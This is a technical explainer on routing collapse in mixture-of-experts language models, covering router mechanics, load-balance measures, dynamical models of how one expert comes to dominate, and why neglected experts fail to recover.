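# Winner-take-all routing in mixture-of-experts models: how experts fall out of use, how to prevent it and how they recover

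## What a learned router does and how to count the experts it uses

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given input. A small trained network, the router (or gate), scores the experts for each input and selects among them. In a language model, the router handles one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token reaches the layer as a vector of numbers. The router and experts learn together from the same training loss, and nobody assigns subjects to experts in advance.

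Mixture-of-experts models go back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, 1991). In the early versions, every expert processed every input and the gate only set how much each output counted. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls this form dense. In the sparse form, only the few highest-scoring experts run and the others use no computation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made this form work at scale, but also reported its characteristic failure. Without intervention, the router tended to choose the same few experts for every input, because the favoured experts trained faster and so were chosen even more often. Routing collapse is the state in which a few experts receive nearly all tokens. A dead expert is one whose share of tokens stays at or near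 zero over a stated window of training.

### One layer, step by step

In a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each block contains a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with N feed-forward networks, called experts.

The router first multiplies the token's vector x by a weight matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a raw score, the logit zᵢ. This matrix is far smaller than the experts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) bases a comparison on a layer of 64 experts in which the token vector and each expert's inner layer are 4,096 numbers wide. A router for that layer needs about 262,000 weights, while the experts hold 3.2 billion.

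A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the softmax temperature, and plain softmax has T = 1. At that temperature, four experts with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 have probabilities 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. At T = 2 the probabilities are closer together, at 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10, and at T = 0.5 the top expert's probability rises to 0.86. The ranking is the same at every temperature, so for given logits and without added noise, T doesn't affect which experts the router selects. It does change the weight each selected expert gets and, through the gradient, how the router learns. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each expert separately, because its sigmoid baseline did better than its softmax baseline.

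Next comes top-k selection. The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores and drops the rest for this token. The selected experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. A residual connection adds y back to x, and the result goes to the next layer. Some models also have a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's output.

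Implementations differ in whether they select the top k logits before or after the softmax. Shazeer and colleagues selected the top k logits first and applied the softmax only to those. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) applies the softmax to all N logits and then selects. With k = 2 and the logits above, selecting first gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while selecting last gives 0.64 and 0.24, which do not sum to one. With k = 1, selecting first always gives the chosen expert a weight of exactly 1, so the router cannot learn from the task because small changes in its logits don't affect the output. *Switch Transformers* can route each token to one expert because it selects last, so the expert's output is still multiplied by a probability that depends on the logits.

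That leads to the question of which parameters a token trains. A selected expert receives a gradient scaled by its probability pᵢ. An expert that the router did not select receives none from this token, and an expert with no tokens in a batch gets nothing from the whole batch. The router receives its gradient through the probabilities. Write gᵢ for the rate at which the loss would rise if expert i's output counted for more (so a negative gᵢ means that the expert is helping). If the softmax covers all the experts, the gradient on the logit of expert j is

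∂L/∂zⱼ = (pⱼ / T) · (sⱼ gⱼ − Σ pᵢ gᵢ)

with the sum again over the selected experts, and sⱼ equal to 1 if expert j is among them and 0 if not. This is the softmax derivative that Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, write as diag(p) − ppᵀ, with selection and temperature put in. For an unselected expert the term sⱼ gⱼ vanishes. Its logit still moves, because the probabilities have to sum to one, but the movement contains no information about what that expert would have produced. If the softmax covers only the survivors, even this movement disappears. The selection itself has no useful gradient in either order: it stays constant until two scores cross, and then it jumps.

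### Many parameters, little computation

The reason to accept this awkward machinery is an accounting advantage. Write P_always for the parameters that every token uses (attention, embeddings, the router, any shared expert) and P_expert for those of one routed expert, added up over the layers. Tao and colleagues give the simplified sums:

total parameters = P_always + N · P_expert

active parameters = P_always + k · P_expert

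Adding experts raises the total number of parameters but barely changes the number used per token, which roughly determines the computation per token. Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, activates 2 of 8 experts per layer and uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. Kimi K3, from 2026, selects 16 of 896 experts and adds two shared experts. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, or 3.7%. The other 2026 models in the survey by Tao and colleagues select between 4 and 22 experts from pools of 128 to 512.

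The extra parameters do help. Shazeer and colleagues compared language models that used about the same computation per token and found perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 24% lower with 4,096 experts than in the baselines. Fedus and colleagues reported pre-training up to seven times faster than for comparable dense models on the same hardware. But the published parameter count includes every expert, even those that no token reaches, so a model with 896 experts per layer would have the same count if half of them were dead.

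### From tokens to load shares

An expert's load is the share of tokens sent to it. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the number of times the router selects the expert, regardless of the weight its output then gets. Top-k routing sends each token to k experts, so the loads sum to k, and most of the measures below first divide them by k to get shares that sum to one.

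Importance is the sum of the routing probabilities that an expert receives over a batch, and it can differ from load. In a top-1 layer, an expert with probability 0.1 for each of 1,000 tokens has an importance of 100, but it receives no tokens if some other expert always scores higher. Shazeer and colleagues sum the probabilities after selection, counting unselected experts as zero, while Fedus and colleagues average the full softmax, so their figures are not interchangeable. Importance and load can differ even when unselected experts count as zero, because one expert may get a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. When Shazeer and colleagues penalised only uneven importance, the importance values were nearly equal, but the busiest expert still had 1.47 times the average load.

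Suppose a layer has eight experts and top-1 routing, and 1,000 tokens split 600, 250, 100, 50, 0, 0, 0, 0 among the experts. An even split would give each expert 125. The table compares the common measures for this case with their values at the two extremes.

| Measure | Even split | 600, 250, 100, 50, 0, 0, 0, 0 | One expert takes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused experts | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | 0 | 1.57 | 2.65 |
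| Maximum over mean load | 1 | 4.8 | 8 |
| MaxVio | 0 | 3.8 | 7 |
| Entropy of the load shares (natural log) | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Effective number of experts | 8 | 2.8 | 1 |

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean. The squared distances from 125 add up to 310,000. Dividing by eight and taking the square root gives 196.9, and 196.9 / 125 is 1.57. Code that divides by seven instead, as PyTorch's standard deviation does by default, gives 1.68. The CV is highest when the same k of the N experts receive every token. It then equals √(N/k − 1), which is 2.65 here but 7.9 for a layer that selects 4 of 256. A CV of 1.57 is therefore worse in a small layer than in a large one. Shazeer and colleagues measured a CV of 3.01 in a 256-expert model trained without any balancing term, and 0.05 with two balancing losses at moderate strength.

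Maximum over mean load, which some papers call the load imbalance factor, is 600 / 125 = 4.8. Wang and colleagues introduced MaxVio (short for maximal violation), which is this ratio minus one, or 3.8 here. It measures how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the mean, as a fraction of the mean. They compute it both globally, over a whole validation set, and for each training batch. The two values can differ because experts that are overloaded in different batches even out in the long run. In their models with a billion parameters, the global MaxVio was 0.72 under one balancing method and 0.04 under another, so 3.8 is far above what a working balancing method produces.

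The effective number of experts is the exponential of the entropy of the load shares. Entropy is −Σ fᵢ log fᵢ, where fᵢ is expert i's share and unused experts contribute nothing. For shares of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.03 nats, and exp(1.03) is about 2.8. A layer that split its tokens evenly over s experts and sent none to the rest would score exactly s. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports the entropy in bits, where the maximum is 3 for eight experts and 7 for 128. Tao and colleagues report how far the entropy falls below its maximum, as a fraction of that maximum, which is 0.50 for the example shares in a layer of eight experts.

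No single one of these measures is enough. If the busiest expert in the example kept its 600 tokens and the other seven shared the remaining 400 about equally, maximum over mean would still be 4.8, and the CV would fall only from 1.57 to 1.44. But no expert would be idle, and the effective number would rise from 2.8 to 4.3. The effective number and the count of unused experts are therefore more useful for detecting dead experts, while the maximum is more useful for estimating how long a training step takes.

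### Same name, different count

Papers from 2026 alone use "effective number of experts" in at least three senses, and figures based on different senses cannot be compared directly. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) and *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) both use one divided by the sum of the squared shares. In the example, this gives 2.3 instead of 2.8 because squaring makes small shares count for less. When this measure and the CV are calculated from the same shares, it equals N / (1 + CV²), so it adds nothing for a reader who already has the CV.

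A bigger source of confusion is whether the effective number of experts is computed for each token or for the whole batch. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, report that an emotion classifier with seven experts used only 1.88 of them. They computed the effective number for each input separately and then took the mean, so the figure reflects per-token entropy, which measures how evenly the router spreads its probability for a single input. Batch entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread after they are averaged over the batch. A healthy router that puts all its probability on one expert for each token, but spreads the tokens evenly over eight experts, has an effective number of 1 by the per-token method and 8 by the batch method. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that balanced loads can hide strong concentration for single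 inputs. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz's diagnosis of collapse holds up because they also counted where the inputs went. In their most extreme run, two experts had the top score for 99.1% of the test samples, and three experts had it for none. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) reports both the per-token and batch measures, as local and global usage.

Even batch entropy can be a misleading measure of load. If every token's probabilities are almost uniform but the same expert's is always slightly the highest, batch entropy is near its maximum while top-1 routing sends every token to that expert. It is safer to compute the measures from token counts first and from probabilities second.

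Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert use has to be counted separately for each layer. Expert 3 in one layer is unrelated to expert 3 in the next, and adding their counts can make two unevenly used layers look even. In the model of *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026), the effective number of experts, computed from routing weight, was 218 of 256 in layer 2 and 159 in layer 15. The paper's baseline averaged 187.6, so a working model can be well below the full count without having collapsed.

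As for "dead", there is no agreed threshold:

- Tao and colleagues count experts that the router never selected.
- *SAGE* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, counts an expert as dead if its load in the current batch is below 10% of an even share.
- Zhang (2026), in *E = T·H/(O+B)*, uses less than 1% of usage on the test set, with 16 experts.
- *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026), a survey, flags any expert that gets less than the even share k/N, but treats this as a prompt to look closer and not as a definition of collapse.

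In the eight-expert example, the first three rules all give four dead experts, and the survey's flag marks six. The rules' counts differ more in larger layers. A fixed 1% cut-off makes sense with 16 experts, where an even share is 6.25%. With 128 experts and top-1 routing, an even share is 0.78%, so every expert in a perfectly balanced layer would count as dead. A threshold relative to the even share works better across layers of different sizes. Counts can also conflict within one paper. Zhang's table for one run lists 12 of 16 experts as dead and 12 of 16 as active at the same epoch, so the two columns must use different criteria.

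Whether an expert counts as unused depends as much on how many tokens are sampled as on the threshold. An expert that receives one token in a thousand on average has about a 37% chance of getting none in a sample of 1,000 independent tokens. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence of disuse in one batch but much stronger evidence over many batches. All of these measures track how many tokens each expert receives, and *How to Loop MoE* notes that those counts can look balanced even if the experts have learned identical functions.

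### What idle experts cost

An unused expert takes up memory even though it does no computation. The accelerator's memory holds its weights and, during training, the running statistics that the optimizer keeps for each weight. Mixtral's published totals imply about 5.7 billion parameters per expert across all layers. If four of the eight experts in every layer were dead, about 23 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters would sit in memory unused.

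Overloaded experts slow the layer down. Large models spread their experts over many devices, and, as *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (2025) describes, the devices with light loads have to wait for the heaviest one to finish. If each of the eight experts is on its own device and time grows in proportion to tokens, the layer takes as long as 600 tokens need, which is 4.8 times as long as the 125 tokens per device of an even split. The devices are then busy for only 21% of the step on average.

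The imbalance between devices depends on which experts share a device. With two experts per device, pairing the two busiest puts 850 tokens on one device against a mean of 250, a ratio of 3.4. Pairing each busy expert with an idle one lowers the ratio to 2.4. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend measuring imbalance per device as well as per expert. Good placement does not remove all of the slowdown, however. In their benchmarks of a single device with a fixed amount of work, median throughput was about seven percentage points lower when tokens were most concentrated in a few experts than when they were least concentrated.

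Some systems limit the waiting by capping the number of tokens each expert processes. Fedus and colleagues set this cap, called the expert capacity, at the even share times a capacity factor. Tokens over the cap skip the layer and pass unchanged through the residual connection. With a capacity factor of 1.25, the cap in the example is 156 tokens, so 444 tokens routed to the busiest expert and 94 routed to the second busiest skip the layer, more than half of the batch. Fedus and colleagues typically dropped under 1% of tokens when they used a balancing loss.

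A cap also distorts the measurements if the log counts tokens after dropping instead of the tokens the router assigned. After dropping, the experts process 156, 156, 100 and 50 tokens. Computed from these counts, maximum over mean falls from 4.8 to 2.7 and the effective number of experts rises from 2.8 to 3.7, although the router has not changed. Tao and colleagues call the counts before and after dropping "requested" and "kept", and the requested count is the right one for judging a router.

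## How a small early lead becomes lasting

The experts in a new layer have the same structure and differ only in their random starting weights, yet a router can end up sending almost every token to one of them. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, gave an explanation that later papers still cite. They used a soft gate, which weights the outputs of all the experts, as in the early dense models. They describe a loop:

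1. By chance, one expert does slightly better than the others on the first few examples.
2. Training lowers the loss by raising the gate's weight on that expert.
3. The larger weight scales up the expert's gradient, so it learns faster than the others.
4. The expert is now better for a real reason, and training raises its weight again.

Step 2 lowers the logit of any expert that helps less than the probability-weighted average, even if that expert is useful. Take two experts with probability 0.5 each at T = 1. Suppose that giving more weight to the first expert's output would lower the loss at a rate of 1.0, and to the second's at a rate of 0.8, so g₁ = −1.0 and g₂ = −0.8. Their weighted average is −0.9. The gradient on the first logit is 0.5 × (−1.0 + 0.9) = −0.05, and on the second it is 0.5 × (−0.8 + 0.9) = +0.05. Gradient descent therefore raises the first logit and lowers the second,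 although both experts help.

The feedback loop is stronger in a sparse layer because top-k routing passes no gradient to the experts it doesn't select, while a soft gate still passes some to the weaker experts.

Eigen and colleagues broke the loop by limiting early use. They kept a running total of the gate weight that each expert had received since the start of training. While an expert's total exceeded the mean by more than a margin m, they set its gate weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one. Suppose four experts have totals of 28, 22, 20 and 20, and m is 5. The mean is 22.5, so the first expert is 5.5 above it and its gate weight is set to zero. Each further example adds 1 to the sum of the totals and 0.25 to the mean. After two examples, the first expert's lead has fallen to 5, so it can receive weight again.

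A fixed margin gets stricter as training goes on, because the totals keep growing. After 10,000 examples, the mean in a layer of four experts is 2,500, and a lead of 5 is 0.2% of that. Eigen and colleagues removed the constraint for a second phase of training. By then every expert had received some training, so a preference for one of them rested on more than luck in the first few examples. Their tables include no run that skipped the constraint, so the paper describes the feedback loop but doesn't measure its strength.

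### Two experts and a threshold

Nothing in the loop so far works against a lead, so it can't explain why some leads fade and others last. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, adds an opposing force and works out whether it or the loop is stronger.

In this model each expert has a score rᵢ. At every step, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the router picks one expert at random according to them. Then every score changes:

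rᵢ ← rᵢ + η (a · [1 if expert i was the pick, otherwise 0] − γ rᵢ + bᵢ)

Here a is the reinforcement for being picked, γ is the rate at which scores decay, bᵢ is a constant push for or against the expert, and η is the step size. When η is small, the random picks average out, and each score follows drᵢ/dt = a pᵢ − γ rᵢ + bᵢ.

With two experts, only the difference between the scores matters. Write y = r₁ − r₂ and h = b₁ − b₂. The softmax gives p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−y/T)), so p₁ − p₂ = tanh(y/2T). Subtracting one score equation from the other leaves

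dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γy + h

The first term is the feedback, the second is the decay, and h is an outside bias towards expert 1.

We first consider h = 0. For a small lead, tanh(y/2T) is close to y/2T, so dy/dt is about (a/2T − γ) y. The lead shrinks if a is below 2γT and grows if a is above it. A growing lead settles where a tanh(y/2T) = γy, because tanh levels off at 1 while the decay stays proportional to y. By symmetry, there is a matching state in which the other expert leads. Above the threshold, the even split is unstable and there are two stable lopsided states. Mathematicians call this change a pitchfork bifurcation.

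With γ = 0.1 and T = 1, the threshold is a = 0.2. If a = 0.3, a small lead grows at a rate of 0.05 and doubles about every 14 units of time, where one unit is 1/η steps. At η = 0.002, a value from Kiselev's simulations, doubling takes about 7,000 steps. The growth stops where y = 3 tanh(y/2), at y = 2.58, and the router then picks one expert 93% of the time and the other 7%. The size of the initial lead affects only how long this takes.

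At T = 2 the threshold rises to 0.4, which the same feedback is too weak to reach. Any lead then shrinks to zero, and the even split is the only resting state. Leads stop lasting once T reaches a/2γ = 1.5.

Now suppose that expert 1 leads, and let a bias against it grow slowly. The leader's state survives until it merges with the unstable state next to it, at which point both dy/dt and its slope in y are zero. With q = y/2T, the slope condition gives cosh² q = a/2γT. Putting this back into the equation gives the critical size of the bias:

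H = 2γT (sinh q cosh q − q)

In the example, cosh² q = 1.5 and q = 0.658, so H = 0.2 × (0.866 − 0.658), or about 0.04. As the bias grows to this value, the leader's share falls from 93% to 79%. Then it drops to 4%, because the only state left is the one in which the other expert leads.

The new leader stays ahead after the bias is removed. It settles at 93%, and dislodging it takes a bias of about 0.04 in the opposite direction. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on the history as well as on the current settings. A temporary disturbance has a lasting effect only if it reverses the lead, since the router undoes anything smaller. An imbalance that arises during training may therefore persist after its cause is removed.

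Kiselev simulated the random update rule in batches of 512 tokens, and the average over 40 runs followed the equation. The bias needed to flip the router also grew with a, as the formula predicts. Collapse began at somewhat lower temperatures than the formula gives, because leads near the threshold grow too slowly to show in a finite run. These simulations test whether the averaging is sound, but not whether real routers follow the rule.

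The rule leaves out much of what happens in a real model. Each expert has a single score that is the same for every token, and the experts have no weights to train. Being picked counts as a success even if the expert did badly. The constants a and γ have no exact counterparts among the settings of a real training run, although weight decay on the router plays a role similar to γ. The equation can show which kinds of behaviour are possible, but it can't predict the value of any threshold in a real run.

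### Eight experts: two outcomes under the same settings

For N experts, Kiselev derives only the behavior near the even state, which becomes unstable at a = NγT. With more than two experts, a lead can last even when a is below this value.

Take eight experts with a = 0.6, γ = 0.1 and T = 1. The threshold is 0.8, so the even state is stable. To look for other resting states, suppose one expert has probability x and the other seven split the rest equally. At rest, the leader's score exceeds the others' by

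d = (a/γ) · (8x − 1) / 7

and the softmax requires

x = 1 / (1 + 7 exp(−d/T))

Solving the two equations numerically gives three states.

| State | Leader's share | Share of each other expert | Effect of a small change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 12.5% | 12.5% | Dies away at rate 0.025 |
| Tipping point | 24% | 11% | Grows at rate 0.026 |
| Lopsided | 98.1% | 0.3% | Dies away at rate 0.087 |

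Small differences among the seven trailing experts also shrink in the lopsided state, so that state is stable against any small disturbance. The same layer with the same settings can therefore stay even indefinitely or give one expert nearly everything. If the other seven have equal shares, the outcome depends on whether the leader's share ever passes 24%, about twice the even share.

The reason is that a small increase in an expert's score raises its softmax share, x, in proportion to x(1 − x), which is greatest at x = 0.5. Two experts each start with that share, so if feedback can overcome decay at all, it can do so at the even split. With eight experts, the even split is at x = 0.125, where the effect is less than half as strong, so feedback can overcome decay only after something else has raised one expert's share.

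The same mathematics appears in statistical physics. Cuff, Ding and colleagues (2012), in *Glauber Dynamics for the mean-field Potts Model*, study a system of many sites, each of which takes one of q colours and tends to match the others. Their condition for a lopsided state is the pair of equations above in different notation. With two colours, lopsided states grow gradually out of the even state, but with three or more they appear abruptly, far from the even state and while it is still stable.

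By this condition, both outcomes are stable when a is between 4.25γT and 8γT for eight experts, and between about 8.6γT and 256γT for 256 experts. So in this model, a larger layer is better protected against small leads, but a large lead becomes permanent over a much wider range of settings.

If real routers behave at all like this, a layer that has recovered from small imbalances for thousands of steps may still get stuck in the lopsided state after one large disturbance, such as a sudden change in the data. In the example, the even state is stable above a temperature of 0.75, but the lopsided state disappears only above 1.41. This behavior would also help explain the two-phase method of Eigen and colleagues. If the even state is stable on its own, a constraint may be needed only during the layer's erratic first steps. In Kiselev's two-expert case above the threshold, by contrast, the first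 small lead would grow again once the constraint was lifted.

The model picks only one expert per step, so its result may not carry over to a layer that selects eight of 256, which might settle on a favoured group instead of one winner.

### Kiselev's trained toy models

Kiselev also trained three small networks, each with two experts. The first had to fit a curve made of two nearly straight pieces with a jump at zero. Each expert could produce only a straight line, so neither could fit the curve alone. The router received the input and produced a weighted mix of the two outputs. Kiselev then added an outside bias h towards one expert and slowly raised and lowered it, continuing training at each value from the previous state.

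When the bias was small, the network used both experts and placed the boundary between them near zero, without any load-balancing term. The minimal equation cannot produce this split because each expert's score is the same for every token, so the same expert leads on all of them. This router's scores varied with the input, so each expert could lead on its own half. When the bias was large, the router sent every input to one expert and the error rose.

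The second network did the same kind of task with hard top-1 selection. A hard choice has no useful gradient, so Kiselev used the softmax's gradient in its place during training (a straight-through estimate). As the bias grew, the load quickly shifted to one expert and the error rose with it. A load-balancing penalty delayed the shift and made it smoother.

The third network classified handwritten digits, again with top-1 routing, and each expert had a hidden layer of only four units. Kiselev averaged the results over five random initialisations. Without a balancing penalty, a larger bias made the load more uneven and lowered accuracy on test images. When the experts were wide enough for one to do the whole task, collapse hardly affected accuracy.

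In all three cases Kiselev imposed the bias from outside. The experiments show that a persistent skew can make a trained router collapse, and that collapse is harmful when one expert is too small for the task. They don't show how often a chance lead is enough to cause collapse by itself. In the hard-routing runs, unlike in the smooth equation, an expert that stops receiving input also stops receiving gradient, so the router may not return to balance even after the bias is gone.

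### Models in which nothing decays

Whether a lead has a limit depends heavily on what the model assumes about decay and about the loss. An appendix to Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, describes a case with no opposing force at all. Each expert has a competence κ, which grows in proportion to the expert's routing probability, and its loss falls in proportion to κ. The routing probabilities follow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type spreads at a rate equal to its advantage over the average:

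dpₖ/dt = β pₖ (average loss − loss of expert k)

For two experts, this means that the log-odds log(p₁/p₂) rise at a rate proportional to the gap in competence, and that gap rises at a rate proportional to p₁ − p₂, so each speeds up the other. Li and colleagues prove that if expert 1 starts with any probability above one half and is no less competent than expert 2, its probability goes to 1. The log-odds grow at least as fast as the square of time. If the product of the two rate constants is 1, a split of 51 to 49 becomes 99 to 1 within about 21 units of time.

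This model has no threshold, and the loser doesn't keep 7%, because nothing decays and competence can improve without limit. In reality an expert's loss has a floor, so the gap stops widening when the leader gets near it, and the weaker expert could catch up if it still received tokens. Li and colleagues call the model illustrative. For more than two experts, they show only that an expert takes everything if its accumulated advantage over each of the others grows without bound, which is close to assuming the result.

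The replicator equation is an assumption about how routers learn. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) derives a similar competition from gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps. The paper studies an output of the form Σ sᵢ vᵢ, where the weights sᵢ are a softmax over trainable scores and the vectors vᵢ are also trainable. The motivation was attention, the part of a Transformer that mixes information from different tokens, but the formula also describes a soft mixture of experts with one input, in which each expert's output is a freely adjustable vector.

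The analysis uses a logistic loss (the usual loss for two-way classification), with all the scores starting equal and the vectors ranked by how well they point towards the target. Training never changes this ranking, and the gaps between the vectors only widen. In the limit, the vector that was best at the start has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0, even though many mixtures with more even weights would have solved the task equally well. This happens because the scores and vectors are trained together, not because of the softmax alone. The accumulated push towards one winner grows only logarithmically with time, so the last part of the convergence is slow.

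The result depends on the loss. Under a square loss, the output reaches its target and the gradient shrinks so fast that its sum over training is finite. The weights become unequal, but in general none goes to zero. Varre and colleagues find that slower convergence leads to stronger concentration. They also tested a loss that compares a predicted distribution with a target distribution, and the effect was weaker than in classification. This case may be closer to a language model, since the next token is rarely certain and the loss can't go to zero.

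Xu and colleagues extend the square-loss analysis to routers and prove that, from any finite starting point, every expert keeps a positive probability in the limit as long as the experts learn at all. But if the experts learn slowly compared with the router, the routing stays close, over any fixed period, to the path it would take with frozen experts, and that path can nearly exclude some of them. The guaranteed minimum probability can also be tiny when the experts learn slowly. A finite run can therefore look like permanent collapse even where the theory rules it out, and a probability close to zero recovers slowly.

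Varre and colleagues saw no comparable concentration when they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid. A softmax gradient compares each item with the weighted average, which a plain sigmoid gradient does not do. This result gives only limited support to the sigmoid routers in some recent models. A router may divide its scores by their sum to get weights that add up to one, which brings the comparison back. Top-k selection also ranks the experts whatever function produced the scores, so those below the cut still go untrained.

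### What a router and an expert learn from the same token

These models leave out a router's ability to treat different tokens differently, which is what makes it useful. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) look at the gradients from individual tokens and find that the feedback has a direction.

Because the logit zᵢ is the dot product of the router's row i and the token vector x, the gradient on that row is a multiple of x. The expert's first matrices also multiply x, so the gradient on each of their rows is also a multiple of x. A token that trains an expert therefore moves the router's row and the rows of the expert's input weights along the same line. If the router drops the unselected experts before the softmax, then over many steps both become weighted sums of the tokens the expert has processed.

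A later token that resembles the earlier ones should then get a higher logit for this expert and produce a stronger response inside it. Ahrac and colleagues checked this in three published models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In all three, higher router scores correlated with stronger responses in the selected experts. In OLMoE, the correlation was already present at the first checkpoint they measured, after 5,000 training steps.

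The correlation could be a by-product, so they also tested whether the experts use this direction. They kept OLMoE's routing fixed and removed the part of each selected expert's input that lies along the router's row for that expert. In 15 of 16 layers, the loss rose 1.6 to 54 times as much as it typically did when they removed other directions taken from the same experts' weights. The experts evidently do use the direction that the router uses to select them.

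They then trained a billion-parameter model whose router had no trainable weights. Each expert kept a running average of the tokens it had received, and each token went to the experts whose averages it most resembled, with a small bias added to the similarity scores to balance the load across experts. Perplexity on the training data was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of bias. A running average of past tokens therefore accounts for much of what a router learns, but the model did noticeably worse on rare tokens.

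Ahrac and colleagues leave the dominance of single experts to future work, but their formula allows a simple calculation to explore whether this coupling leads to specialisation or collapse. If training moves an expert's row by a small multiple of x, the expert's logit for another token x′ changes in proportion to the inner product of x and x′. Suppose there are two groups of tokens, with vectors (c, 1) and (c, −1), which share the component c.

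- With c = 0, the inner product is 1 within a group and −1 between groups. An expert that gains on one group loses equally on the other, so the groups drift towards different experts.
- With c = 3, the inner product is 10 within a group and 8 between groups. An expert that gains on one group gains 80% as much on the other, and a lucky start on a few tokens becomes a lead on all of them.

The feedback is the same in both cases, but the tokens have more in common in one than in the other. Ahrac and colleagues point out that token vectors inside a model do not generally average to zero. Xu and colleagues prove that when a router begins by treating all inputs alike, how fast the routing of two groups first separates depends only on the difference between their features, because whatever shifts both groups equally cancels out. If that difference is small, or has little or no component along the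 current gradients, the routing separates slowly at first. Meanwhile, one expert's lead across the whole batch can keep growing.

### Useful specialisation and harmful lock-in

Some winner-take-all behaviour is intended. Eigen and colleagues trained a model with two mixture layers, each with four experts, on handwritten digits shifted at random within the image. After both training phases, experts in the first layer had divided the images by the digit's position, and those in the second had divided them by which digit it was. A few experts dominated for any given image, but the model used every combination of experts across the whole dataset.

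Specialization differs from collapse in that the winning expert changes with the input. An expert that gets 95% of one kind of token and few of the rest may be usefully specialized. If it gets 95% of all tokens, the router is pointless, and the damage depends on how much the task needs the other experts. Accuracy can stay high after a collapse if one expert is large enough to handle the task alone, as in Kiselev's digit classifier. A small benchmark can therefore fail to reveal that most of the layer's parameters contribute nothing.

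Balanced loads don't show that a router has learned to tell tasks apart. Li and colleagues note that a router that picks experts at random has perfectly balanced loads, but its choices carry no information about the task. In their experiments on mixtures of text-classification tasks, with most of the model frozen, load-balancing losses evened out the loads but hardly changed the extent to which each expert's gradients came from a single task.

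A router's choices can also become fixed while every expert stays in use. *Ban&Pick* (2025), which studies models with many small experts, argues that routing settles early in pre-training, before the experts have matured. The experts that the router already favours for a subject keep receiving data on it and become more specialised, while a balancing loss limits how dominant any of them can become. By the end of training, such an expert may be the best one for its tokens, but only because it was trained on them. Token counts don't show whether another expert would have done better with the same training.

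## Why an expert that has fallen behind stays behind

An expert that has lost its tokens through the feedback loop often doesn't win them back, or does so only very slowly, even if it later becomes the better choice. The softmax makes a small probability slow to grow, top-k selection cuts off the gradient to experts it doesn't select, and weight decay shrinks the weights of an expert that gets no training.

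### A small probability slows its own growth

Suppose for now that every expert runs and that T = 1. The gradient on expert j's logit is then pⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ), where ḡ is the probability-weighted average of all the g's. Because the difference is multiplied by the expert's own probability, an expert with a probability of 0.01 gets a gradient only a hundredth the size of the difference, however far it is ahead of the average.

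The same factor appears again when the change in the logit becomes a change in probability. A small increase dz in one logit raises that expert's probability by p(1 − p) dz. Adding 0.1 to the logit therefore raises the probability by about 2.5 percentage points at p = 0.5, but by only about 0.1 points at p = 0.01.

Both steps use the softmax Jacobian, the matrix J = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Xu and colleagues therefore write the motion of the probabilities, for gradient descent in very small steps, as dp/dt = −J²g. With two experts this becomes

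dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² Δ

where Δ is the other expert's g minus this one's, so a positive Δ means that this expert deserves more weight. With Δ = 1, the probability grows at a rate of 0.125 from an even split. At p = 0.01 it grows about 640 times more slowly.

With more than two experts, the best one can even fall further behind. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies the same mathematics in reinforcement learning, where a softmax chooses among actions and training raises the expected reward. Each logit moves at a rate equal to its action's probability times its advantage, which is the action's reward minus the current average. Suppose three actions have rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. The average reward is 0.861. The best action's logit rises at 0.01 × 0.139 = 0.0014, while the second-best action's rises at 0.94 × 0.039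 = 0.037, about 26 times as fast. This happens because the worst action pulls the average below 0.9, the second-best action's reward. If the worst action's probability went to the second-best action instead, the average would be slightly above 0.9, so the second-best action's logit would fall while the best action's rose.

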